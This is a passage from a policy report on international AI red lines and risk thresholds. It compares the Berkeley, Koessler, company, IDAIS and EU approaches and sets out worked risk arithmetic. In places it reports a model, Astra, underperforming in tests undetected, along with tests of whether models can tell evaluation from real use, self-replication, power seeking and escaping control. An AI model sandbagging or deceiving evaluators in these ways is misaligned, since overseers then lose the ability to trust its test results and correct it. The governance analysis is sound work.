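| Persuasion and manipulation | outdoes existing methods of fraud, or produces misinformation that causes immediate severe harm | how severe the harm must be |
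| Deception | can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators about its capabilities or safety | how evaluators would find out |
| Toxicity | produces illegal content on request, or has a strong link to large-scale violence or human rights violations | whose law applies |
| Discrimination | exceeds accepted industry limits on bias and produces a substantial disparity in outcomes | which industry standard applies |
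| Socioeconomic disruption | can displace a substantial number of jobs without measures such as a basic income, leaving large groups destitute | how many jobs, and who provides the measures |

Some of these thresholds are demanding. Astra would very probably have crossed the cyber threshold, and OpenAI released it. The two positions are closer than they look, because Raman and colleagues think that crossing some thresholds should lead only to stricter risk management, rather than an immediate stop to development or deployment. That is sensible for a list that runs from nerve agents to biased credit scoring, but it greatly weakens the meaning of "intolerable".

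Whether a model crosses the threshold in the last row depends largely on what governments do, since a developer cannot introduce a basic income. A company could hardly use that threshold to decide whether to release a model, though it may be a good argument for government action on jobs.

The thresholds for CBRN weapons are the most precise. Raman and colleagues place "substantial" help somewhere between help that a study can barely detect and help that is severe. That leaves a margin of safety, and it also avoids punishing developers whose tests are sensitive enough to pick up small effects. A model poses an intolerable risk if, at any stage of an attack, it does one of the following:

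- It raises the attacker's probability of success by at least 25 percentage points.
- It raises the accuracy, completeness or another key quality of an attack plan by at least 25 points on a scale of 0 to 100.
- It takes a non-expert at least halfway to the level of a human expert, provided that this is a gain of at least 10 points.

Raman and colleagues equate the figure of 25 with the "yellow line" that Anthropic was using for this type of test, and severe help with Anthropic's "red line", at which a non-expert reaches expert level. They adopted Anthropic's scale but set the stopping point lower on it. Campaigners later proposed building a whole floor from company thresholds, and this is a small example of how such borrowing could make a rule stricter. Raman and colleagues justify 25 by the margin of safety and the comparison with Anthropic, not by an estimate of how many extra attacks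 it would permit.

Raman and colleagues also discuss the baseline, meaning what an attacker could do without the new model. Most trials compare the model with an internet search. A developer might prefer to compare it with other models already on the market, since an attacker could use those instead. They accept that this comparison can be informative but warn against relying on it, because a series of models, each only slightly more helpful than the last, could all pass. They are most concerned about models with openly released weights, which a developer cannot withdraw.

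Deception matters to all the other categories because a model that hides its abilities can make every other test worthless. Direct methods of detecting deception are immature, so Raman and colleagues suggest measuring how well a model can tell a test from real use, an ability it would need in order to deceive. A model without this ability would guess correctly about half the time. Unless there is strong evidence that the model is aligned, they would treat 60% accuracy as intolerable. They would test for it often during training and stop scaling up the model if it reached that level.

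They call this number preliminary and admit that a model that knew it was being tested could answer at random and still score 50%. Astra underperformed in OpenAI's tests without being detected, which suggests that the danger is real. This does not show that Astra would underperform unprompted, but the Berkeley threshold is about what a model is capable of.

### Whether safeguards count

Raman and colleagues depart from the Seoul formula in one important way, by arguing that some thresholds should ignore a model's safeguards because users can get round nearly all of them with trick prompts or remove them with further training. Such a threshold works as a red line, although the Berkeley group say they are not explicitly drawing any.

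The industry usually defines thresholds differently. Schuett and colleagues define a capability threshold as an ability *together with* adequate mitigations, citing among their sources a June 2025 survey of industry practice on risk categories and thresholds by the Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry body that took part in the Paris workshop. OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI*, a page about the same workshop, likewise describes thresholds as predefined points at which additional mitigations are required. Under these definitions, a developer that crosses a threshold has to add safeguards, whereas under the stricter Berkeley reading extra safeguards would not help.

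Which of them is right depends partly on how good safeguards are, and that changes. Raman and colleagues, writing in early 2025, limited their verdict to "at this point in time". Astra resisted trick requests far better than its predecessor, but its remaining failures would be too many if the requests were for a pathogen. The Berkeley argument is much stronger for models with open weights, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model and the developer cannot monitor what happens next. A common definition could reasonably count safeguards only for models that stay on a company's servers.

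### From a limit on harm to a limit on ability

The Berkeley thresholds begin with what a model can do. Koessler and colleagues had proposed starting from the other end, with the harm. Their method has three steps:

1. Define a risk threshold for the harm in question.
2. Build a risk model that traces the paths from a model's abilities, and from other factors such as the theft of its weights, to that harm.
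3. Use the risk model to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would keep it below. That level becomes the capability threshold.

A developer then tests its systems against the capability threshold as usual. The risk threshold affects the decision indirectly, by determining where the capability threshold is set. US nuclear regulators do something similar when they use safety goals to judge whether power plants need new requirements.

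The method corrects a fault in company practice. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that developers mostly asked whether an ability *could* lead to large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that was. This can make thresholds too strict, since an attacker may have no access to the model or society may have strengthened its defences. It can also make thresholds inconsistent, so that one unintentionally permits far more risk than another.

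Setting a numerical limit on risk is difficult because the number means little until someone has fixed its scope. Koessler and colleagues give the example of US rocket launches, where regulators replaced separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast with a combined limit of 100 in a million. The new limit is more than three times as high as each old one but permits about the same total risk. An international limit on AI risk would also have to specify a period. A yearly limit suits companies' planning, but a terrorist group may take several years to develop a biological weapon, and a one-year assessment would miss that risk. The definition also has to make clear whether indirect effects count, and whether the limit applies to the total risk or only to the risk that a model adds.

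For a danger that already exists, they usually prefer to limit the increase in absolute terms, because the same percentage rise means many more deaths from heart attacks than from shark attacks. But they find it unclear whether the baseline should include rivals' existing models, or even their future ones. If it included future models, each company could behave recklessly on the grounds that its rivals were about to.

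Other industries have set limits on risk, but they don't agree on the level. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Operators commonly have to keep reducing risks between such levels until the cost would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues found limits ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year across different industries and countries. These limits differ by a factor of 100,000, in fields with much better data than AI.

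Some of that variation comes from differences in benefits. Koessler and colleagues would allow a higher limit for a technology that does more good, and they see weighing harms against benefits as the central question. Raman and colleagues would allow such trade-offs only below the intolerable level. They hold that no benefit can excuse a failure to make reasonable efforts to avoid an intolerable risk. The two views are compatible if governments do the weighing once, when they write the floor, but they conflict if developers can repeat it for each release and argue that a model is valuable enough to justify an exception.

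### One floor, two limits

A simple example shows how much depends on the risk model. All its numbers are invented. Suppose that states agree on a floor under which no AI system may add more than 0.01 catastrophic attacks a year, or one in a century on average. Suppose also that an attempt without AI succeeds 0.1% of the time. If a model affects only the success rate, then

extra attacks per year = attempts per year × (success rate with the model − success rate without it).

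Two developers accept the floor and agree on the unaided success rate. One assumes ten attempts a year worldwide, and the other assumes two.

| | Ten attempts a year | Two attempts a year |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks expected without the model | 0.01 a year | 0.002 a year |
| Extra attacks allowed by the floor | 0.01 a year | 0.01 a year |
| Largest permitted rise in the success rate | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
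| Highest permitted success rate | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Compared with no AI | double | six times |

A developer that assumes ten attempts a year may let its model double an attacker's chances, while one that assumes two may let its model multiply them by six. They can both follow the same rule honestly, because nobody knows the true number of attempts. If there are really ten, the second developer's model adds 0.05 attacks a year, five times what the states thought they had allowed. If states agree on a prohibition but not on a risk model, the actual limit therefore depends on each developer's assumptions.

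The gap widens when other assumptions vary too. A capable model might lead more people to attempt an attack. If it raised the number of attempts from ten to fifteen a year and doubled the success rate to 0.2%, it would add 0.02 attacks a year, twice the limit. The baseline can also rise with each release. If there are ten attempts a year and each new model may add 0.1 percentage points to the success rate left by the previous one, five releases can raise the rate from 0.1% to 0.6% even though each complies.

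A direct test could not settle the matter, even if it were ethical. A trial would need more than 20,000 people in each of two groups to have a good chance of distinguishing a 0.1% success rate from a 0.2% one, according to the standard sample-size formula. Real trials are far smaller, so they measure something easier, such as the quality of a written plan or success at one stage of the work. Developers then need a risk model to interpret the result.

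The Berkeley figure of 25 points runs into the same difficulty. Suppose that an attack succeeds only if every stage does, that the stages are independent, and that the overall chance of success is 0.1%. A model that raises success at one stage from 50% to 75% multiplies the overall chance by 1.5, to 0.15%. With ten attempts a year, that adds 0.005 attacks, half of what the invented floor allows. A model that raises success at a different stage from 5% to 30% has the same 25-point effect in a trial, but it multiplies the overall chance by six, to 0.6%. That adds 0.05 attacks a year, five times what the floor allows. The Berkeley threshold would be stricter than necessary for the first model and much too lenient for the second. However, two laboratories could apply it and get the same answer, which nobody could promise for the floor.

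### Why the estimates cannot decide alone

Koessler and colleagues think a risk threshold should inform a company's decision about whether to release a model, alongside capability thresholds and expert judgement, but should not determine it until risk estimates improve. Their main reason is that the risk is extremely hard to estimate. There are few past incidents, the worst outcomes are rare, and nobody understands well how AI systems work or why they fail. There may also be dangers no one has thought of.

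Estimates of biological risk can vary widely even without AI. Raman and colleagues mention a study by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which estimated that a laboratory accident could cause a pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years. Other experts heavily contested the assumptions behind both figures.

The necessary information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have intelligence on the number, capabilities and aims of malicious actors. In the invented example, the developers disagreed about the number of attempts, the one quantity that an AI company is badly placed to know. Governments could supply it, perhaps as an official range that every developer had to use. This would leave developers much less freedom in the calculation without requiring officials to test models. It would be difficult to do internationally,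 since intelligence agencies rarely share such estimates with rivals, and the agencies may not know the answer either.

The third difficulty is that a company that must stay below a risk threshold has an incentive to produce low estimates. It can choose convenient assumptions and present the result with what Koessler and colleagues call "an added veneer of plausibility". They suggest that regulators verify the estimates or require companies to involve outside assessors. A company could also have different people estimate the increase in risk at each stage of a biological attack, such as planning and acquisition, which would make it harder for anyone to steer the total towards a desired result.

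Risk thresholds can be useful even if crossing one does not automatically lead to a ban. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing one could oblige the company to inform its board or a regulator, or to run further tests. They would even let a company keep a capability threshold that was too lenient by its own risk estimate, if it had good reasons to distrust the estimate or if the capability was very beneficial. Such discretion is reasonable given the state of the science, but it seriously weakens a hybrid design, because a company could override the agreed minimum when it doubted its own estimate.

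Risk modelling had not solved these problems by 2026, when Jackson, Raman and colleagues still judged the companies' wording too loose to enforce consistently. Better uplift trials than the small ones Anterola and colleagues reviewed would help to estimate the success rate at each stage, but not how many people intend to try.

### Who should decide

Raman and colleagues want researchers and civil society to assess how severe the harms to society are, regulators to set the levels of severity that society accepts, and developers to keep their models below those levels. A developer would have to prove this with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough, and governments would need enough technical staff to check it. Raman and colleagues think that self-regulation has been inadequate and that setting the tolerance for risk "cannot be left to industry actors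 alone".

This is close to a hybrid design within one country. But Raman and colleagues also have developers estimate the risk of single catastrophic events, which in the invented example means choosing the number of attempts. Koessler and colleagues consider a similar arrangement in which regulators impose risk thresholds and leave companies to set the capability thresholds. They like that companies would have a reason to find better and cheaper safeguards. The drawback is that regulators would need a lot of expertise to check the companies' estimates, and might have to produce their own.

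CFG adds the international part that these proposals mostly lack. Governments would agree on common thresholds, and by the end of 2025 each country would create a regulator to apply them, in whatever form it chose. CFG bases this on nuclear power, where the International Atomic Energy Agency describes what national regulators should do and lets countries decide how. A country could also accept an AI model that another country with adequate laws had already found to be low-risk. However, the common thresholds would be capability thresholds, so developers would have less to decide than in a hybrid design. States would draw on developers' frameworks when writing their agreement.

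Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts about these choices in September and October 2024 and published the results in August 2025. They invited 379 people, 268 from the OECD's network of AI experts and the rest researchers from outside it. Of these, 166 rated some or all of the 98 statements. Another 45 people took part in a public consultation with six open questions, held over the summer.

The experts disliked having either companies or governments set thresholds alone, and on average they were neutral about having the two set them together. They also rejected a transitional arrangement in which companies alone set thresholds for now and governments take over later (−1.03 on the scale from −2 to 2), though events have since roughly followed that order. Whoever sets the thresholds, the experts wanted input from academic and research institutions (1.43), civil society (1.28) and intergovernmental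 organisations (1.19), slightly more than from the companies themselves (1.12). They were less supportive of input from the general public (0.66).

The neutral score for joint threshold-setting is hard to interpret. Respondents rated a statement that both governments and companies should set thresholds, and the division into outer bounds and individual thresholds appeared only as an example in brackets. Some may have been rating the general idea of governments and companies writing rules together, which worries people for reasons that have little to do with a floor.

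The expert respondents supported international harmonisation (1.14), but the statement asked only that countries set thresholds "in similar ways" as far as possible, which is less than adopting the same thresholds. They more strongly supported making thresholds verifiable by outsiders (1.56) and enforceable by governments (1.46). They opposed a single risk threshold for all unacceptable risks (−0.67) and favoured separate thresholds for different harms, such as deaths and economic damage (1.22).

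Respondents were also unenthusiastic about the Koessler method, which Schuett had helped to develop. Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds scored 0.56. Private-sector respondents were neutral (−0.08) on the closely related statement that capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds, while the others were mildly in favour (0.70). Both results fit with respondents' strong agreement that reliable methods of estimating risk are lacking (1.23) and that companies may play down risks to stay under a threshold (1.44).

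Uuk and colleagues, whom Raman and colleagues cite, found similar support in an earlier survey from 2024, in which between 51% and 78% of experts wanted third parties to set intolerable-risk thresholds. Almost 97% thought it technically feasible to halt development or deployment as soon as a model breached one. Experts can think a halt feasible without favouring it, however, and respondents to the later survey were evenly balanced on whether a breach of a risk threshold should block a release.

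Schuett and colleagues call their results "suggestive rather than authoritative". All the questions were optional, only 116 people finished the survey, and between 126 and 128 answered the questions about who should set thresholds. Respondents may have understood the key terms differently, despite the definitions provided. The survey did not include a question on whether thresholds are a good idea, and a few participants objected to its assumption that more capable models are more dangerous. The survey also predates every framework published for the Paris summit. About two-thirds of those who gave a location lived in the United States, the United Kingdom, France or Canada, so the survey provides little evidence of what China or most of the developing world would accept as a common limit.

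## The Global Call for AI Red Lines and the plan to build on company thresholds

By 2025 researchers could offer governments several definitions of intolerable risk, but no group of governments had promised to adopt one. That September, the organisers of a new campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asked governments to commit to an agreement first and left the definitions for later.

Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley led the campaign. According to the campaign's press release, The Future Society is a non-profit that advises policymakers on AI, and the Berkeley centre studies how to build systems aligned with human preferences. The organisers later counted more than 300 prominent signatories,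 including 12 Nobel laureates and 10 former ministers or heads of state.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a short signed statement, urges governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 and to make the red lines "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". It also calls for the red lines to build on and enforce existing global frameworks and voluntary corporate commitments, so that all advanced AI providers are "accountable to shared thresholds".

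Shared thresholds are the difficult part, because each company has set its own. A regulator could enforce each company's commitments as they stand, but every company would then answer to a different rule. To get shared thresholds, somebody would have to choose one company's wording over another's or write something new. Among the campaign's leaders, CeSIA has mostly pursued shared thresholds, and The Future Society has mostly pursued enforcement.

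Supporters have also understood the deadline differently. CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation* is an interview with Gabriel Wang of AI4NGO, a group that helps civil society organisations use AI. He hoped that states would endorse first proposals at the 2026 summit in India and consult more widely in Geneva. On his timetable, a UN resolution or a joint ministerial statement could then launch negotiations for a binding treaty by the end of the year, but the call's own wording requires an enforceable agreement by then.

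### Why the call names no lines

The signatories list dangers, from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment, but do not propose any prohibitions. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, objected online that the central question was what the lines were. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, the executive director of CeSIA, replied that the exact wording was "pretty finicky" and had to come out of a dedicated negotiation. Even the core team was too unsure of the wording, and he thought that including a specific line would have been "likely suicidal for the whole project".

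The organisers did publish examples separately. The ones Wang listed for CIVICUS include bans on AI in nuclear command and control, on social scoring and mass surveillance, on systems that help to create weapons of mass destruction, and on systems that improve themselves without human authorisation. Habryka thought most of these lacked a clear point at which drastic action would follow. To show this, he invented three more in the same style, including a ban on AI systems that threaten the jobs of any substantial fraction of the population. He considered all three terrible policy but found nothing in the campaign's wording that would rule them out. He expected conflict once people discovered they had signed up to different things.

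Segerie conceded that there is a grey area and the negotiation could be painful. But he did not think a line has to fall at a natural break. A nuclear regulator can choose a limit such as a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year, and could as easily have chosen one ten times higher or lower. In his view, the important thing is that a threshold exists and states enforce it.

That is a good answer to the charge that any line would be arbitrary, but it is less helpful on measurement. Estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to show with much confidence whether a system exceeds whatever number is chosen.

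Habryka's worry about the signatories was reasonable too, since people who want red lines disagree about where to put them. *Drawing the Line* (2026), by the human rights and technology group Global Partners Digital, calls for bans on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing and systems built to manipulate people. It argues that these bans merely apply existing human rights law. The GCSP article on what the US and China agree about lists four extreme risks, and only one of them, large-scale manipulation, is also on Global Partners Digital's list. The other three are cyber escalation, help with biological and chemical weapons, and highly autonomous systems that escape control.

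Developers' frameworks are much closer to the GCSP list, so a floor built on company thresholds would leave out most of what the human rights groups want, however well drafted it was. The campaign's broad wording helped it collect signatures but postponed this argument.

### Merging the companies' own limits

In a research plan for the campaign, Segerie proposed filling the gap by comparing the large developers' safety frameworks and merging their thresholds for unacceptable risk into one minimum, so that diplomats could hear that every major laboratory already supported it. CeSIA began work on the idea at a workshop in New York in October 2025.

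He calls many of the companies' limits weak or vague, and wants better risk modelling partly to show that some laboratories' thresholds are too high. He would have states agree on the prohibition in a treaty but leave the measurements out of it. A technical body would define how to test for violations and update the definition as the science changed. An international verification body, perhaps the existing network of government AI safety institutes, could check compliance.

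This design is only partly hybrid, because developers would draft the first thresholds but the technical body would then take them over. Having a body that can revise the thresholds also protects against banning too early, which worries Segerie. OpenAI was afraid to release GPT-2, a 2019 model that is weak by current standards, and he thinks banning models at the level of its successor, GPT-3, would probably have been a mistake.

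The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, treats the limit of acceptable risk as a judgement about what a society is willing to accept, and wants elected representatives involved. Segerie's method instead begins with limits that companies chose for themselves. Parliaments could tighten those limits later, but the debate would start from the companies' numbers.

### Two thresholds for automated research

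Segerie suggested starting with two thresholds for the same danger, which is that AI takes over AI research and speeds it up so much that people can no longer follow it. The two are OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, from its April 2025 framework, and the threshold that Anthropic called AI R&D-5.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the company measures | time needed for a generational improvement, such as from its model o1 to o3 | growth in the effective training compute of the world's most capable model |
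| Speed that crosses the threshold | five times the pace of 2024 | twice the average pace of 2018 to early 2024 |
| Period | sustained for several months | one year |
| Another way to cross it | a superhuman research scientist agent | a projection that growth will reach this pace |

Effective training compute is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for algorithms that get more out of the same hardware. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year. Two years of that growth in a single year would be a 1,225-fold increase (35 × 35), which the company rounded to about 1,000. OpenAI's example of its accelerated pace is an improvement that takes four weeks, so the same improvement would have taken about 20 weeks in 2024.

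The two measures can be compared if one assumes that they track the same underlying progress from the same normal pace. They then give different answers:

- If research runs at three times the normal pace for a year, it produces three years of progress. Anthropic's threshold is two, so the developer is well over it. OpenAI's threshold is a fivefold speed, so the developer is under it, unless it has also built the superhuman research agent.
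- If research runs at five times the normal pace for three months and then returns to normal, the year contains 5 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.75 = 2 years of progress. That just reaches Anthropic's threshold, and it probably crosses OpenAI's too, if three months counts as "several".

On these assumptions, a developer that sustains OpenAI's fivefold pace for three months or more will also reach Anthropic's threshold, but a developer can be far over Anthropic's threshold without reaching OpenAI's. The only minimum that both companies "already support" is therefore OpenAI's, the looser of the two. If negotiators chose Anthropic's, OpenAI would be accepting something new, and the campaign would lose its best argument, that the companies already support the minimum.

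The measures also differ in ways that agreeing on a number would not fix. Read literally, Anthropic's measure covers growth in the world's best model, whoever built it, and a company might cross the threshold by buying an enormous number of chips, without automating any research. OpenAI's measure requires the model itself to cause the improvement, but OpenAI decides what counts as a new generation. A merged text would need a single quantity, and an outside body would need the data to calculate it.

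Another problem is that neither company promised never to build such a system. OpenAI's text requires a halt until it has specified adequate safeguards. Under the same formula, it paused some work on Astra and released the model within a month. In this report's terms, that is a capability threshold, and a treaty that copied it would not contain a red line.

By September 2026 OpenAI had announced that it was rewriting its 2025 framework, though it apparently still used that framework to assess Astra that month. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the version of its policy that Segerie quoted, and it has revised the policy repeatedly since. The February rewrite also dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause, so even a later version with an identical measure of research speed would not include the same commitment to stop.

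Supporters of the plan could take this as a reason to hurry, since a treaty would make the promises binding before companies withdrew them. But a company can change its policy much faster than states can agree a treaty. Biological weapons would probably be a better place to start than automated research, because nearly all the developers' frameworks already cover them, although the companies would still have to agree on how much help from a model is too much.

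### Holding each company to its word

When the campaign began, The Future Society held that AI companies' own policies cannot provide real enforcement. Its later work keeps those policies but has someone other than the companies enforce them.

In December 2025, The Future Society brought together 76 experts from 16 countries, including staff from government AI safety institutes and frontier companies, for a closed session on red lines. The session took place at the Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and the rule of law held that year in London. Its report on the session presents ideas that gathered notable support, but says that the specific red lines do not represent a full consensus.

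Participants broadly agreed that governments should not wait for an ambitious treaty. They preferred gradual harmonisation, in which governments write safeguards into public procurement, financing and the rules for particular sectors, and countries adapt model laws to their own systems. Several wanted court rulings to extend the existing biological, chemical and nuclear weapons treaties to AI, because a new negotiation might produce something weaker.

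For systems that escape human control, the report recommends holding frontier companies to their own safety frameworks. Many companies have already written down internal limits, so regulators would mainly check whether they keep to them. This is much easier than Segerie's plan to merge company thresholds, because a single country can start alone and nobody has to reconcile a threshold of a fivefold speed-up with one of a twofold speed-up.

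But each company would still choose its own rule, and could weaken it. By March 2026, Anthropic's policy no longer included a pledge to pause, so a regulator comparing the company's conduct with its policy could not have enforced one. A company that expects a fine for breaking a promise also has a reason to promise less. The experts suggested cryptographic commitments as a partial remedy. These are tamper-proof records of what a developer claimed about a system before releasing it. They would stop a company from quietly changing its account of one model, but it could still write a weaker policy for the next.

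There was strong consensus on mandatory third-party testing before release, and some participants proposed licensing private bodies to do it. Many thought that red lines would be purely symbolic without a technical way to verify them. They were also doubtful about the danger Segerie had picked as his starting point. They noted that AI systems already help to train and improve other AI systems and that the process is continuous, so any limit on it would be arbitrary and contentious. Segerie accepts that AI systems already do this but still wants a limit.

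The two approaches could work in sequence. A regulator that spent a few years checking companies against their own frameworks would learn which thresholds an outsider can test. A technical body would need to know this before it merged the thresholds.

### The Beijing lines as a draft floor

The best-known short list of actual prohibitions predates the Global Call. It came from the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where scientists from China and the West met in Beijing in March 2024. The meeting was hosted by the Beijing Academy of AI and the Safe AI Forum, a project of the research organisation FAR.AI, which described it in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao were among those who called for red lines. The IDAIS statement contains five, some of which could be applied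 much more precisely than others.

**Replication and improvement.** No system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The ban on copying is the easiest part of the statement to test, because an evaluator can put a model in an isolated environment and see whether it can copy itself. The ban on self-improvement is vaguer, because it is unclear whether one approval at the start of a project covers every later change.

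The Beijing line also fits badly with the two company thresholds, which limit the speed of research regardless of whether anyone gave permission. A developer that approved and assisted with every step could speed up its research tenfold, exceeding both companies' limits without breaking the Beijing line. If a model made one trivial change to itself overnight without permission, it would break the Beijing line but come nowhere near either limit. Developers would therefore have to write new thresholds for this prohibition instead of using their existing ones.

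**Power seeking.** No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence". This is the least precise of the five because nobody has defined how much power is undue. An agent that opens an account with a cloud provider to finish a task has already gained a little. At the Athens session, participants discussed a version that would deny advanced models direct access to the hardware that hosts them and to large financial or cloud computing services. That rule is cruder and would block some harmless work, but an auditor could check compliance more easily.

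**Weapons.** The earlier example of biological weapons comes from this line. Besides the word "substantially", its weakness is that it covers help to "design" weapons of mass destruction, while much of the difficulty for a real attacker lies in making and delivering them. The second half of the line, which forbids systems to violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions, may be meant to cover those steps. But those conventions bind states, so a treaty would have to explain what it means for software to break one.

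**Cyber attacks.** This red line would prohibit any system "able to autonomously execute cyberattacks" that cause serious financial loss or comparable damage. Negotiators could make this fairly precise by replacing "serious" with a sum of money. But Astra very probably has this ability already, if OpenAI was right to designate it Critical, and the prohibition makes no allowance for safeguards. States that adopted it as written in late 2026 would therefore have to order a released model off the market or begin with an exemption.

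They could avoid this by dropping the words "able to" and prohibiting the attacks themselves. Developers would then set the capability thresholds and safeguards, as in a hybrid design. But this would give up much of what the scientists wanted, because a ban on the ability takes effect before any harm occurs.

**Deception.** Under the statement, no system should be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines. A fully successful deception leaves no evidence, so evaluators can only test for it indirectly, as OpenAI's testers did when they pushed Astra to underperform without being noticed. Astra could do this, but the statement does not specify what success rate would count as "consistently".

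The scientists knew that the lines were unfinished. They called for methods to put them into practice before there was a meaningful risk of anyone crossing them. It is now too late to do that for cyber attacks. Developers would have to demonstrate convincingly, by testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof, that their systems would not cross a line. Countries would lose access to global markets if an international audit found their regulation below a common standard. However, the statement gives developers no explicit role in setting thresholds.

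### How far governments have moved

The experts at the Athens session considered coordination between the United States and China a prerequisite for any universal red line on loss of control. Some coordination took place in 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two countries held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of their trade consultations. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two presidents then agreed on a channel for AI safety.

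Before the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he wanted the two sides to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and warn each other of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. None of these aims is a prohibition, but sharing testing practice could still help, because two governments that test models differently would not know whether they were enforcing the same threshold.

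The Shenzhen meeting produced one commitment that resembles a red line. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The commitment restricts how the two countries' armed forces use AI and does not require developers to set thresholds.

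A broader promise between the US and China is more doubtful. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports one, but no more prominent outlet is known to have confirmed the phrase "minimum guardrails". In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asks for closer coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, which are aims rather than rules.

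On the same day, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His domestic policy is similar. According to GCSP, an executive order of June 2026 rejects mandatory licensing and directs agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to frontier models before release.

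Other governments have gone further, at least in their public statements. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 9 November, France announced the Paris Call for AI Security, which both governments and companies support. Seven companies joined at the start, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, according to *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026). Developers commit to disclosing known risks and planning ways to interrupt their models. Evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and the less sensitive results should go into a public directory.

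In the Paris Call, as in the Seoul commitments, companies promise procedures and no state defines a forbidden outcome. The French announcement included no timetable or sanctions. President Macron has since argued that companies should have to accept the call's principles to enter markets, as dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reported. The Beijing scientists proposed a similar penalty for countries. Macron's idea is a serious one because a large group of importing countries could impose the condition without waiting for the United States or China, but so far it is only his suggestion.

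The United Nations has moved most slowly. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to all countries, first met in Geneva in July 2026. Just before the meeting, Global Partners Digital asked the chairs to include red lines in the official outcome. On 24 November, Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that states must use the Dialogue and a new UN scientific panel to agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate them, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). His request suggests that the Geneva meeting had not produced either.

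A day earlier, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres had called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he wanted states to develop it within a year. If they took the full year, they would finish almost eleven months after the campaign's deadline, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December. The summit's formal request, as quoted by dpa-AFX, was only that member states should "begin discussions".

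Autonomous weapons, one of the campaign's examples, are a discouraging precedent because states have discussed them for far longer. In November countries agreed in Geneva to spend two more years on a possible accord, without committing to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, complained that this was the fourteenth year of talk. Activists blamed Russia and the United States in particular.

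The Global Call's deadline will almost certainly pass without an agreement. The last major opportunity on the Athens list is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump and Xi are due to meet there, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But Trump is unlikely to sign what he rejected in November. A resolution to open negotiations, which would satisfy Wang's version of the deadline, also looks unachievable in the time left.

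In March, Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) had argued that rapid progress towards global rules might become politically feasible only in a crisis. The break-in at Hugging Face that summer was at least a serious warning. Over the following months, governments set up a channel for reporting incidents and called for more testing, but did not agree on anything that a developer's model must never do.

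## The European Union: named risks, company-set acceptance criteria

The 27 member states of the European Union have gone further than any of the global efforts by agreeing on binding law. Their AI Act, adopted jointly with the European Parliament in 2024, bans a list of practices and places extra duties on companies that develop the most advanced models. An accompanying Code of Practice describes how those companies can fulfil their duties and lets them decide how much risk from a model is acceptable. The EU therefore combines government-written prohibitions with company-set thresholds, but most of the thresholds have little to do with the prohibitions.

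### What the Act forbids outright

The prohibitions are in Article 5 and have applied since February 2025. The banned practices include manipulative or deceptive techniques, social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images, and emotion recognition at work and in education, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). INNOQ's *Prohibited AI Practices*, which summarises the original eight categories, also mentions real-time biometric surveillance and predictive policing based solely on profiling. In 2026 legislators added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. That ban took effect on 2 December, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

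The Act's ten prohibitions are red lines in the strict sense. The law contains some limited exceptions, but *Chapter II*, an online guide to the Act, explains that where a prohibition applies, no assessment, documentation or consent can make the practice lawful.

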